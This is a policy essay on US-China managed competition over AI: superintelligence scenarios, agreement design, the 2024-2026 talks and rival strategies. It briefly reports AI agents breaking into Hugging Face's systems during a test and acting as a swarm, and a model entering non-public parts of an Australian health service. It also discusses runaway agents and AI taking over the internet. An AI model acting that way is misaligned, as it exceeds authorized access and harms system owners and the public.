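World One is the hardest scenario for agreements between the two rivals. Sullivan and Feldman say that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from getting there. Beijing would almost certainly treat such an attempt as intolerable, so the most important red line would forbid something Washington was seriously considering. An incident channel would be valuable because AI systems might interact in ways neither side expected. But officials might hesitate to send an alert about a runaway system, because it would also reveal how advanced their AI was. Both countries would have a strong interest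 in preventing loss of control, and Sullivan and Feldman consider a mutual restraint agreement plausible, though fragile because of distrust, weak verification and the large reward for breaking it.

World Two looks calmer because Washington, with no close competitor, could slow down by itself while safety work caught up. It could share safety methods with little risk, because its lead would rest on hardware and expertise that China could not easily copy. Most serious incidents would involve American models, so the channel would mainly carry alerts from Washington to Beijing. But Powell's rising state is now the United States, and China has a reason to act before the gap becomes permanent. American promises of restraint would face all the problems that Patell and Guest describe. Sullivan and Feldman also expect China to start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence, so an agreement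 negotiated beforehand might not last long.

World Three is more dangerous for everyone but may suit managed competition better. If each side can copy the other's breakthroughs quickly, a secret lead does not last, and the gain from cheating falls. Terrorists and smaller states could soon obtain very powerful systems too, which strengthens the case for cooperation against them. Sullivan and Feldman think this added danger could make a restraint deal with China more viable. The channel would carry many alerts about systems that neither government controlled, so the duty to help stop attacks from one's own territory would matter more than the promise not to order them. But easy copying makes any pause riskier, because a follower that breaks it can catch up sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond.

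In World Four the temptation shifts to Washington. The United States would be far ahead but would expect to lose its lead soon, like Powell's temporarily strong state. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that it could use this window to block others or could strengthen its defenses instead. A red line against sabotaging AI programs would restrain Washington when sabotage was most useful. China might also be racing secretly, which a channel for reporting accidents would not reveal. Even cooperation to keep AI from terrorists could cause friction, because Beijing might suspect Washington of using it to keep China behind as well.

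The four worlds without superintelligence are much closer to the rivalry Rudd had in mind. In World Five, red lines and channels would mainly cover cyber, biological and military misuse, and neither side could expect one breakthrough to settle the contest. In World Six, Washington has time for safety work, but China might see little reason to accept rules written by a rival that is comfortably ahead. In World Seven, the carve-outs would conflict with commerce. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that America might release or widely license safe versions of key systems to win users, and it would then be awkward for America to ask China to restrict its own open-weight models. In World Eight, managed competition would mostly mean ordinary diplomacy over trade, standards and hacking.

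### The dispute over very powerful AI

Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that managed competition could withstand even the arrival of very powerful AI. He pointed to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow kept building weapons while negotiating limits on them. He also thought powerful AI would give the United States and China new risks to manage together. He was reluctant to call the result a stable equilibrium, but he believed a great-power war was avoidable.

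Labenz struggled to picture a stable outcome. He imagined each country racing to defend itself against the other and creating a lasting threat of catastrophe. He was also unconvinced by a well-known proposal in which each country would threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects to deter it from seeking dominance.

Earlier in the interview, Sullivan said he had a hard time with ideas such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and preferred to work on more concrete risks. His confidence therefore seems to apply mainly to powerful AI in a world that otherwise works much like today's. In the later article with Feldman, he allows that a lead might become impossible to close, but treats this as the extreme case.

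The disagreement is mainly about that extreme case. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the reasoning. Today, human researchers limit how fast AI improves. Once AI systems can do most of the research, the pace depends on how good those systems are, so the country with the best AI also improves fastest and a small lead grows by itself. If automated research sped up progress tenfold in the leading country, that country would make five years' worth of progress at the old rate in the six months before its rival reached the same point. The weaker country could then no longer enforce a red line, because it could not impose consequences for crossing it.

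Several analysts doubt that a lead would be so decisive. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country would still have to turn human-level AI into wealth and military power, which might sometimes be unworkable or too expensive. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true technological dominance. Patell and Guest argue that a dominant country would also need to limit the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require meeting several difficult technical conditions at once. The follower may also benefit from copying. In Gan's model, about four fifths of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's advances, though this share is a result of the model's assumptions, not a measurement.

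Sullivan is probably right about AI that becomes very powerful gradually and spreads fairly quickly, because the two governments would have time to notice that an agreement no longer suited them and change it. His examples do not support the stronger claim that agreements would also survive sudden advances. No Soviet or American missile program threatened to make the next one ten times faster, and in Powell's model a large enough jump makes negotiations fail even when both sides are perfectly informed.

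Even a lead that isn't decisive can cause trouble, because governments act on what they fear. CNAS wants Washington to open channels with China on AI, but also to rehearse ways to stop China from developing human-level AI and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each step may be prudent by itself, but a Chinese official who reads the whole list could reasonably conclude that the talks would last only as long as America was ahead.

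Even rules that are easy to follow today could become harder to keep. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would probably encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions. The 2024 statement on human control might not last if one side feared that the other's AI could disable its missiles before a human had time to react.

By October 2026, Sullivan did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He still expected that getting through the period would require some kind of diplomacy.

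### Designing agreements that can adapt

Sullivan and Feldman advise Washington to prefer policies that work in several possible worlds or that it can reverse, and to have a plan ready for each world. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one world to another. This helps one government adapt, but an agreement between two governments needs its own ways to change.

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a stated level. For instance, the two governments could agree that once any system can do most of the work of developing its successor, they will meet within a week and both adopt stricter testing. Such a rule is easiest to agree on while neither government knows which country will reach that level first. CNAS recommends tracking key performance thresholds but warns that human-level AI may not arrive at a single observable moment. The company that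 builds the system will know before anyone else that it has reached the stated level, and may have reasons not to disclose it.

Powell's argument implies that triggers are risky, because crossing one signals to the losing side that power has shifted, which can make it panic. Several low thresholds would be better than one high one, because each would mark a smaller shift in power and leave time to bargain again. Imposing the same duties on both countries, whichever crossed the threshold, would also help.

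Review clauses set dates for revising the terms. The 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses called for a review every five years, which would be far too slow for AI. In Gan's example, a promise to detect cheating within a year might be adequate when a follower needs 12 months to catch up. A year later, detection after ten months would still meet the standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader. Reviews every six months would fit the model's pace better.

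Frequent reviews also have a drawback. If each review might end the agreement, both sides put less weight on the future, as they did in the worked game because of the 20 percent chance of an ending. The agreement should therefore continue automatically unless both governments choose to change it. Either government could still withdraw, but neither would have a regular occasion to do so.

Standing technical groups can update definitions and tests between summits, but their Cold War record is mixed. In 1972 Washington and Moscow set up a permanent commission to handle questions about their arms agreements and promised to discuss limits on any missile defenses that used new physical principles. When the Reagan administration wanted to develop such defenses in the 1980s, it reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow more testing, over objections from Moscow and many senators. The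 commission could clarify technical questions but could not make the administration give up these defenses.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did better. Its expert panels reassess the evidence at least every four years, and governments can tighten the cuts on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. Unlike with AI, however, no country expected to gain a military advantage from these chemicals. An AI group could use the same method for less contentious matters, such as what counts as an incident. Patell and Guest think continuing contact would also give Beijing fresh evidence about American intentions as leaders change, although they caution that governments can easily say things they don't mean.

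Rules that define a violation by its effects become outdated more slowly because they do not depend on a particular technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was therefore already illegal, although governments only added that family of agents to the lists in 2019. A ban on cutting off a rival's electricity would similarly cover attacks using AI systems that nobody has invented yet.

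This approach suits harms that the victim can survive and answer. It is much less useful against a capability that would leave the victim unable to respond, because a country might need to break the rule only once. For those capabilities, the governments would need earlier triggers and much better ways to check what the other side is building.

Reducing the gain from cheating is harder. Patell and Guest discuss having each country place valuable assets in escrow, to be forfeited if it breaks the agreement, but they doubt the assets could be valuable enough to outweigh overwhelming power. Gan finds more promise in having both countries commit to the same amount of safety research during a pause. In his example, this makes the agreement more valuable and cheating less attractive, and extends cooperation from about 19 months to more than 25.

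## How the official dialogue fared as AI advanced, 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials held two confirmed sessions on AI, one in Geneva and one in New York, 28 months apart. Trump and Xi also discussed AI at three summits in 2026. This thin record tests only part of managed competition, namely whether the two governments kept talking as the models improved, and at what pace. Neither government has yet accepted a limit that it would gain much by breaking, so nobody knows whether either would keep one after a shift in AI capabilities.

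### Geneva and the two years after it

The Geneva meeting of May 14, 2024 followed from a promise Biden and Xi had made at Woodside six months earlier. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and had worked on the chip controls, led the American side with Seth Center, a State Department envoy. Yang Tao, the diplomat who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. He also spoke for the technical agencies in his delegation, which included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

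The statements afterward reflect the mismatch that Singer blames for the failure. The Americans had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. When Sullivan visited Beijing that August, the Chinese government said a second round would follow at a suitable time. It had not happened when Biden left office in January 2025, although the two presidents had by then made their statement on nuclear weapons.

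That same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Few people in Washington had expected a Chinese company to be so near the frontier. American politicians responded by calling for tighter chip controls. The two governments did not resume the Geneva talks, so a surprise in AI capability is evidently not enough by itself to bring them together.

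Beijing showed some interest again in October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. The Chinese account listed AI among several promising fields for cooperation. The meeting took place more than five months before the model usually credited with reviving the talks.

### Mythos, the Beijing summit and the June controls

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and the company gave selected organizations access instead of releasing it to the public. Trump visited Beijing about five weeks later.

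Mythos probably explains much of AI's place on the summit agenda, though not the summit itself, which he and Xi had been planning since Busan. Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is much closer to the fear Mythos had caused than to anything the two sides discussed in Geneva. China had its own reason for concern. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies, so Chinese engineers could not use Mythos to look for flaws in software that both countries used.

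The summit produced an agreement to start new talks on AI safety. The first session took another four months to arrange.

Meanwhile, in June, the Commerce Department unilaterally used export rules to limit foreign nationals' access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. The order changed little for Chinese companies, which Anthropic had already shut out. But it treated a finished model much like an advanced chip, and most American proponents want chips kept out of the safety talks. Officials who met to discuss the dangers of Mythos would now be discussing a product that the United States had formally denied to China.

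Mythos gave the two governments a shared danger to discuss, but it also gave Washington another AI capability to keep from China. Washington's efforts to protect it came before any talks about the danger, because a government can issue an export order without anyone else's consent.

### Kimi K3 and the Hugging Face break-in

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and the dispute over distillation and sanctions followed. Bessent, who floated the sanctions, was also in charge of the AI talks on the American side. China's commerce ministry, which accused Washington of double standards, later announced the September AI session. In effect, the same institutions were handling both the dispute and the dialogue. That made it easy to tie one to the other, but it also meant that the people tempted to retaliate knew what they might lose. The dispute did not stop the two sides from meeting two months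 later.

K3 also strengthened the American case for talking. Washington can ask its own companies to build safeguards into their models, but those safeguards protect less if a Chinese company offers a comparable model without them. But a country that has nearly caught up has less reason to accept limits. If Rudd is right that Beijing wants joint governance mainly when it is behind, China should have become less interested in it after K3. Chinese officials still asked later for detailed rules on reporting incidents, so either the pattern is weaker than Rudd suggests or Beijing still considered itself well behind.

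In the other July episode, AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Of the events of 2026, this one pushed most clearly toward talks, because nobody had ordered the break-in, neither country gained from it, and there was no foreign government to punish.

The change in Bessent's agenda is the best evidence of its influence. In May he stressed terrorists and criminals. By September 21 he was describing a formal channel with an emergency hotline, meant to build a common understanding of risks such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). Other things could have contributed, including OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, but that was the same kind of accident and so supports the same conclusion.

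### September 2026: AI joins the trade talks

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York in September for the eighth round of their economic consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the agenda included tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement, as well as AI. The ministry called the AI session the first under the trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid and constructive", diplomatic language that generally indicates polite disagreement.

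The negotiators were much more senior and less specialized than those in Geneva. He Lifeng is a vice premier, while Yang ran one department of a ministry. Both He and Bessent have direct access to their presidents, as Rudd wanted. But they handle economic relations, and neither can speak for the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, whose conduct several of the proposed red lines would restrict.

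Moving the AI dialogue into the trade talks also ties it to the trade truce, which the two governments have extended only until January 10, 2027. If the truce collapses, the dialogue may lose the meetings where it has taken place.

There was little time for substantive discussion in New York. A person connected with the Chinese negotiating team said the schedule had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The remarks appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel.

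### A first step or a wasted chance

Close observers of the talks disagree about what September achieved. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, calls the agreement a good first step. He reasons that incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Official and semi-official Chinese voices were warmer. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI. A commentary in China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), welcomed a new platform for regular contact, where the two countries could assess risks together and avoid misjudging each other.

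Jeffrey Prescott, a former Biden administration official writing for the Carnegie Endowment, was much harsher, judging that the two leaders had wasted their chance.

A good deal of evidence supports Prescott. The governments had known since May that they would hold AI talks, and the Hugging Face break-in had given them a concrete case to work through. Presidents rarely give a technical subject this much attention. Yet the governments published only a few sentences on AI, with no definition of an incident and no named contacts. In the same days they settled other matters in detail. China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and to send two pandas to an American zoo, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

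But coal is an easier subject, since both governments already know how to buy and sell it. September was an improvement on Geneva. The two sides agreed on something to build together, used nearly the same wording in both texts, and named a month for the next exchange, none of which they had done after Geneva.

Whether the step was real depends on what officials did afterward. Two months is a reasonable time to appoint duty officers, but on November 17 the public still had no information about who would staff the channel. That favors Prescott's reading of the summit's immediate results. The agreement may still prove useful, because it gives officials on both sides permission to start work and the governments could still add the details.

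### What became of the November round

Preparations for the next round were more promising than those for Geneva. In October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

Their agendas overlapped in one important place. Yuyuan Tantian listed three subjects for November:

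- a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behavior count as a serious loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and some consequence for a government that fails to report;
- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

Bessent's list for November also included the incident channel, along with testing methods and human control. Both sides therefore wanted to work on incident reporting, whereas in Geneva they had shared almost no topics. They would probably have disagreed over the penalty for not reporting, and the Trump administration had already told the UN Security Council that it opposed new global structures for AI.

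It is unclear whether the round took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen, and on November 10 he expected the leaders' meeting there to advance the new dialogue. He Lifeng also attended the summit, so the two chief negotiators could have held a session. But neither Xinhua's account of the November 19 meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks to CNBC the next day mentions one. On November 24, Abiri still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

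Most likely, no substantial technical round took place before the summit ended, and AI came up mostly between the leaders. China's commerce ministry has publicized similar meetings promptly. On the day of the summit, it announced that the Board of Trade, another body that Trump and Xi had created in May, had held its first meeting by video six days earlier, according to Ng. If AI specialists had met under the same trade consultations, the ministry would have had good reason to announce that too. The governments may still have held a quiet session, or they may have decided to count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange.

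The Board of Trade took six months to hold its first meeting, compared with four for the AI dialogue. Slow progress on AI may therefore have more to do with how the two governments work than with any special reluctance to discuss AI.

It is unclear what the leaders agreed about AI in Shenzhen. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described covers far more military activity than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But both governments published the 2024 statement, while only the American side has described the new understanding. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI, and there is no common text that either government could quote to the other.

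The two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Xi said their teams' communication had to keep up with the leaders' own. That could lead to a round of technical talks. But the meeting lasted only about an hour, and Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and Chinese purchases from American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could help build trust.

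Tensions over chips did not help the dialogue. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, listed a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and the new American chip curbs among the problems surrounding Trump's trip to China. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the spying allegations in the Nvidia scandal.

### The pace of the talks and the pace of the models

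| Meeting | Who took part | What they discussed on AI | Published result | Time since the previous meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House, State Department and Chinese ministry officials | Risks and misuse for the Americans, restrictions for the Chinese | Separate statements, no date for a second round | None before it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Reopening official talks | Agreement to start a new dialogue | 24 months |
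| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Bessent and He, then Trump and Xi | Incident alerts and runaway agents | A dialogue, an incident channel and a further exchange by November | 4 months |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, with their chief negotiators in the city | Human control of AI | No common text; Bessent reported an understanding on military AI | 2 months |

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its leading model, the day before the Geneva meeting. The research group METR measures AI agents by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the agents complete about half the time. For GPT-4o, this was roughly ten minutes. In a March 2025 paper, METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months more recently.

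Over the 28 months between Geneva and New York, the slower rate gives four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. The faster rate gives seven, or a 128-fold increase, which would turn ten minutes into about 21 hours. This is an extrapolation, but the higher figure is close to what leading agents can do in late 2026, when they often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. The officials in New York were therefore dealing with a different kind of system from the one their predecessors had discussed in Geneva.

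Chinese models trail American ones by much less time than passed between the two sessions. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in hacking ability. The cyber figure is more useful for these talks because their main subject has been misuse. Both figures describe models that people outside the companies can use, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones they have not released.

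If the cyber gap of six to seven months held for Mythos, which was announced in April 2026, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills by October or November. The two governments were due to hold their second session on preventing this at about the same time. The delay may be longer, since Mythos was ahead of the models then on public sale. Even so, when a dialogue first meets five months after a new danger appears, most of the likely warning time has already passed.

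Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The most capable models that anyone can download are therefore Chinese, and Washington can do little about their misuse without Beijing's cooperation.

The intervals in the last column of the table shrank from 24 months to two, in large part because the 2026 calendar gave Trump and Xi four occasions to meet: the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in China, a state visit by each leader, and the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet in mid-December. Most years will offer fewer occasions, so contact at this pace will last only if lower-ranking officials begin to meet between summits.

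Competition moved faster than cooperation all year. Washington restricted access to Mythos within about two months of its announcement, while the first AI session took five months to convene. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions soon after K3 appeared. The November chip rule came out while staffing for the incident channel was still unsettled. Rudd's framework lets both sides compete freely while they cooperate, but only cooperation requires the rival's consent, which favors competition when AI advances quickly.

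The causes of the September agreement are uncertain. Mythos and Hugging Face came before it, but so did a trade truce, a new American president and a year of planned summits. DeepSeek's R1 was also a shock, and no talks followed it. Most plausibly, the trade truce made meetings possible and the events of 2026 determined what they covered on AI. A few meetings cannot prove this, but they do show that the dialogue survived new export controls, a threat of sanctions and an argument over theft, all within six months. It has not yet faced a crisis over Taiwan, which stopped earlier talks, or a serious AI accident that crossed from one country into the other.

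### What Trump says and what his officials propose

Throughout these months, Trump spoke about AI very differently from the officials negotiating over it. He repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more measured line. In September Trump agreed to the alert system, but during the same visit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On November 10 Bessent argued that as the technology advanced, the two countries would have to manage new kinds of risk together. Nine days later Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes. That afternoon, according to Xinhua, Trump told Xi that he wanted closer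 cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence".

These positions are more compatible than they sound. A president who dislikes regulation can accept an alert line because it doesn't limit what American companies may build. The same president can also accept comparing testing methods, as long as the methods don't become requirements.

The next items on the list are harder because a government can hardly promise them without imposing duties on its companies. Beijing's planned agenda included some consequence for failing to report an incident, and Abiri wants the talks to move on to what developers must do before release. Abiri writes that an idea that has already become policy in the United States is an obstacle to his proposal.

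Rudd's framework needs negotiators who can commit their presidents. Bessent evidently could commit Trump to a phone line, but Chinese officials have little reason to believe he could commit Trump to mandatory testing. They may see no point in making concessions to find out.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could go ahead while federal cooperation moved slowly, building some trust and a framework that others might later adopt. California has signed climate agreements with Chinese agencies, and many leading AI companies are based there. Its regulators could usefully compare reporting rules with their Chinese counterparts, but the federal government would still have to handle the cases most likely to start a crisis, because state regulators could not warn Beijing about a classified test or speak for the American military.

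## The case for winning, the case for binding limits, and Beijing's refusal of the label

Some critics think Washington should try to win the rivalry, while others think AI is too dangerous to leave open to competition. Both groups can cite the slow talks of 2024 to 2026 as evidence against managed competition. Beijing attends the meetings but has never accepted Rudd's framework.

### Winning the rivalry

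Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the House committee on China, made the case for winning in their 2024 Foreign Affairs essay *No Substitute for Victory*. They credited the Biden administration with strengthening alliances and restricting technology exports, but thought it was squandering those gains on a short-term thaw. In their view, managing competition puts meetings and stability ahead of results. They argued that Washington should try to win because Beijing is trying to.

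They defined victory as a China whose rulers had given up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and whose people felt free to explore other kinds of government. To achieve this, they would accept more friction, reduce economic dependence on China and spend far more on defense, including $20 billion a year for five years on forces in Asia. They denied wanting forcible regime change or war. In *The high cost of failing to contain China* (The Washington Post, 2024), they complained that the columnist Fareed Zakaria had laid out the risks of countering China without weighing the harm of failing to do so.

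One of their examples bears directly on Rudd's framework. In March 2022 Biden warned Xi not to give material support to Russia's war in Ukraine. Two years later Secretary of State Antony Blinken said China was overwhelmingly the main supplier of Russia's war machine, and Pottinger and Gallagher say Washington had responded with only token pushback. "Material support" defined the limit poorly, because Chinese companies mostly sold electronics and machine tools that also have civilian uses, and Beijing could deny that these sales counted. Negotiators would have the same difficulty defining limits on AI, which is at least as dual-use as machine tools.

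Foreign Affairs printed three replies, along with Pottinger and Gallagher's answer, as *What Does America Want From China?* (2024). Rush Doshi, who had just left Biden's National Security Council, argued that an open policy of ending Communist rule would make the rivalry a matter of survival for China's leaders and leave them little reason for restraint. He also found it ironic that the hawks had revived the engagement era's hope for a more liberal China, and pointed out that the end of Communist rule in Russia eventually led to Putin. Doshi instead wanted Washington to offer "tactical reassurance" by regularly explaining what it is and isn't doing on particular issues, so that Beijing doesn't assume the worst.

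Weiss and Steinberg, in *The Perils of Estrangement*, argued that American pressure is as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it. They also saw no reason to expect nuclear-armed leaders to give up without a fight. Paul Heer, formerly the top East Asia analyst in US intelligence, thought Pottinger and Gallagher had misread China's aims. In his view, Beijing ruthlessly pursues power and influence but considers imposing its system on the world too expensive and probably unachievable.

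Much of this dispute is about how the Chinese Communist Party behaves when it feels weak. Pottinger and Gallagher argued that Marxist-Leninist dictatorships become more aggressive as they become more comfortable. They cited Richard Pipes, a historian and adviser to Ronald Reagan, who expected the Soviet Union to moderate only if it failed and worried about its ability to govern. Doshi expects a leadership that believes Washington wants it gone to become more aggressive when it feels weak.

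Reagan's record gives some support to both sides. The Cold War ended on American terms after years of pressure. But ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* points out that Reagan's approach needed Mikhail Gorbachev as a willing partner, and Xi has spoken with contempt of how the Soviet party let itself be dissolved. Reagan's approach also created serious danger, since some Soviet officials may have mistaken a 1983 NATO exercise for preparations to attack.

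China's own history is more useful. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel studied the country's 23 territorial disputes since 1949. Beijing compromised in 17 of them, most often when it faced serious unrest at home, as it did after the Tibetan revolt of 1959. It used force in six, usually when its position in the dispute was getting worse. So Pipes may be right about trouble at home, but losing ground to a rival seems to have made Beijing more likely to use force. A growing American lead in AI looks much more like losing ground than like unrest at home, though border disputes are only a rough guide to AI.

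Even if Pottinger and Gallagher are right about the Party, their argument doesn't apply to every part of managed competition. An incident channel gives Beijing neither money nor power. Doshi notes that they accept diplomacy from a position of strength, provided it is a process and not a goal. Their argument is much stronger against easing chip controls in return for promises, or sharing safety methods that would also improve Chinese products.

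### Using a lead in AI to set terms

Amodei proposed an AI version of victory in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI first and use it to gain military superiority. It would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, and eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same deal.

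This plan is more attractive than pressing China until it gives in, because the losing side gets something. If AI can cure diseases and make countries much richer, a share of those benefits would be a very large reward. The plan also gives a temporary lead a purpose. Amodei wanted the democracies to turn their lead into a lasting settlement, whereas Sullivan wants the United States to stay ahead indefinitely.

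Labenz told Sullivan that the plan sounded to him like regime change, since it would have China "give up competing with democracies". A government could stop competing and stay in power, but the coalition would also promote democracy, so Chinese leaders would probably see the plan as Labenz did. Sullivan said he admired Amodei but disagreed. He told The Cognitive Revolution that American policy should protect American interests and deal with China's government as it is. He did not rule out political change in China, but he had seen Xi consolidate power and expected that to last.

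Sullivan's objection is practical as well as moral. If an agreement is meant to end in one side's surrender, that side has no reason to enter it and will see any safety talks along the way as part of the plan to defeat it. Sullivan has a harder time explaining why Beijing should see his own policy differently. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release and shaped policy under Biden. The idea is that whoever builds human-level AI first will dominate from then on. So while officials renounced overall victory over China, many people in Washington thought AI might bring it anyway.

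The coalition plan depends on a lead being decisive, which is uncertain, and on China waiting quietly while the lead grows. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States came close to an overwhelming advantage. He also sees a contradiction in assuming that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength.

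### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei now worries much more about that last question. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down because AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the agents in the Hugging Face break-in worked together as a swarm. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

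His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
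- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In 2024 the American lead was supposed to make China accept terms. In this 2026 plan, it also gives American companies room to be careful. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the lead.

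The arithmetic is tight. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and works at half speed for a year while the follower continues at full speed. The leader makes six months' worth of progress, the follower makes twelve, and the lead is gone. The slowdown has delayed the leader's models by six months, exactly the length of the lead it used up. Without Chinese restraint, then, an extra year would cost a year of lead. Even McGuire's estimate of the current lead is only eight months. (The follower would probably slow down somewhat too, because it learns from the leader's advances.)

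Amodei therefore needs either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead, and he has asked for both. In the same essay, he urges Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to block smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called this proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the eventual need to cooperate with China while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead.

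Xiang describes the plan fairly, though wanting both things isn't irrational. Amodei's language makes it harder to win support for the plan. A policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objects to his descriptions of China as a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". It cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. Chinese officials are unlikely to welcome the description either.

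In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken toward them. Amodei's central claim is that the size of the risks depends on how developers train, test and, if necessary, hold back their models. That is a reason to regulate American companies whatever China does. But he also says a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, so American law would leave some of them free to be careless.

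### Why moving fastest may not win

Many officials would reject even a careful slowdown because they think victory depends on speed. Lawfare quotes Hegseth saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. This makes sense if AI is about to improve itself, because a country could then lose the whole contest by taking three months for testing.

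The political scientist Michael Mazarr argued against speed as a strategy in a 2026 piece for the Carnegie Endowment. His earlier RAND study, *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness* (2022), traced the long-term success of great powers to qualities such as effective institutions, widely shared opportunity and a willingness to learn. By this reasoning, a country gains little from having a model a few months early if its companies, schools and armed forces can't use it well.

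The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in the wide adoption that Sullivan also worries about, because it has put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. It also argues that public trust will help decide the contest. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin warns that combining full acceleration with denying China technology could produce something worse than the threat it is meant to prevent.

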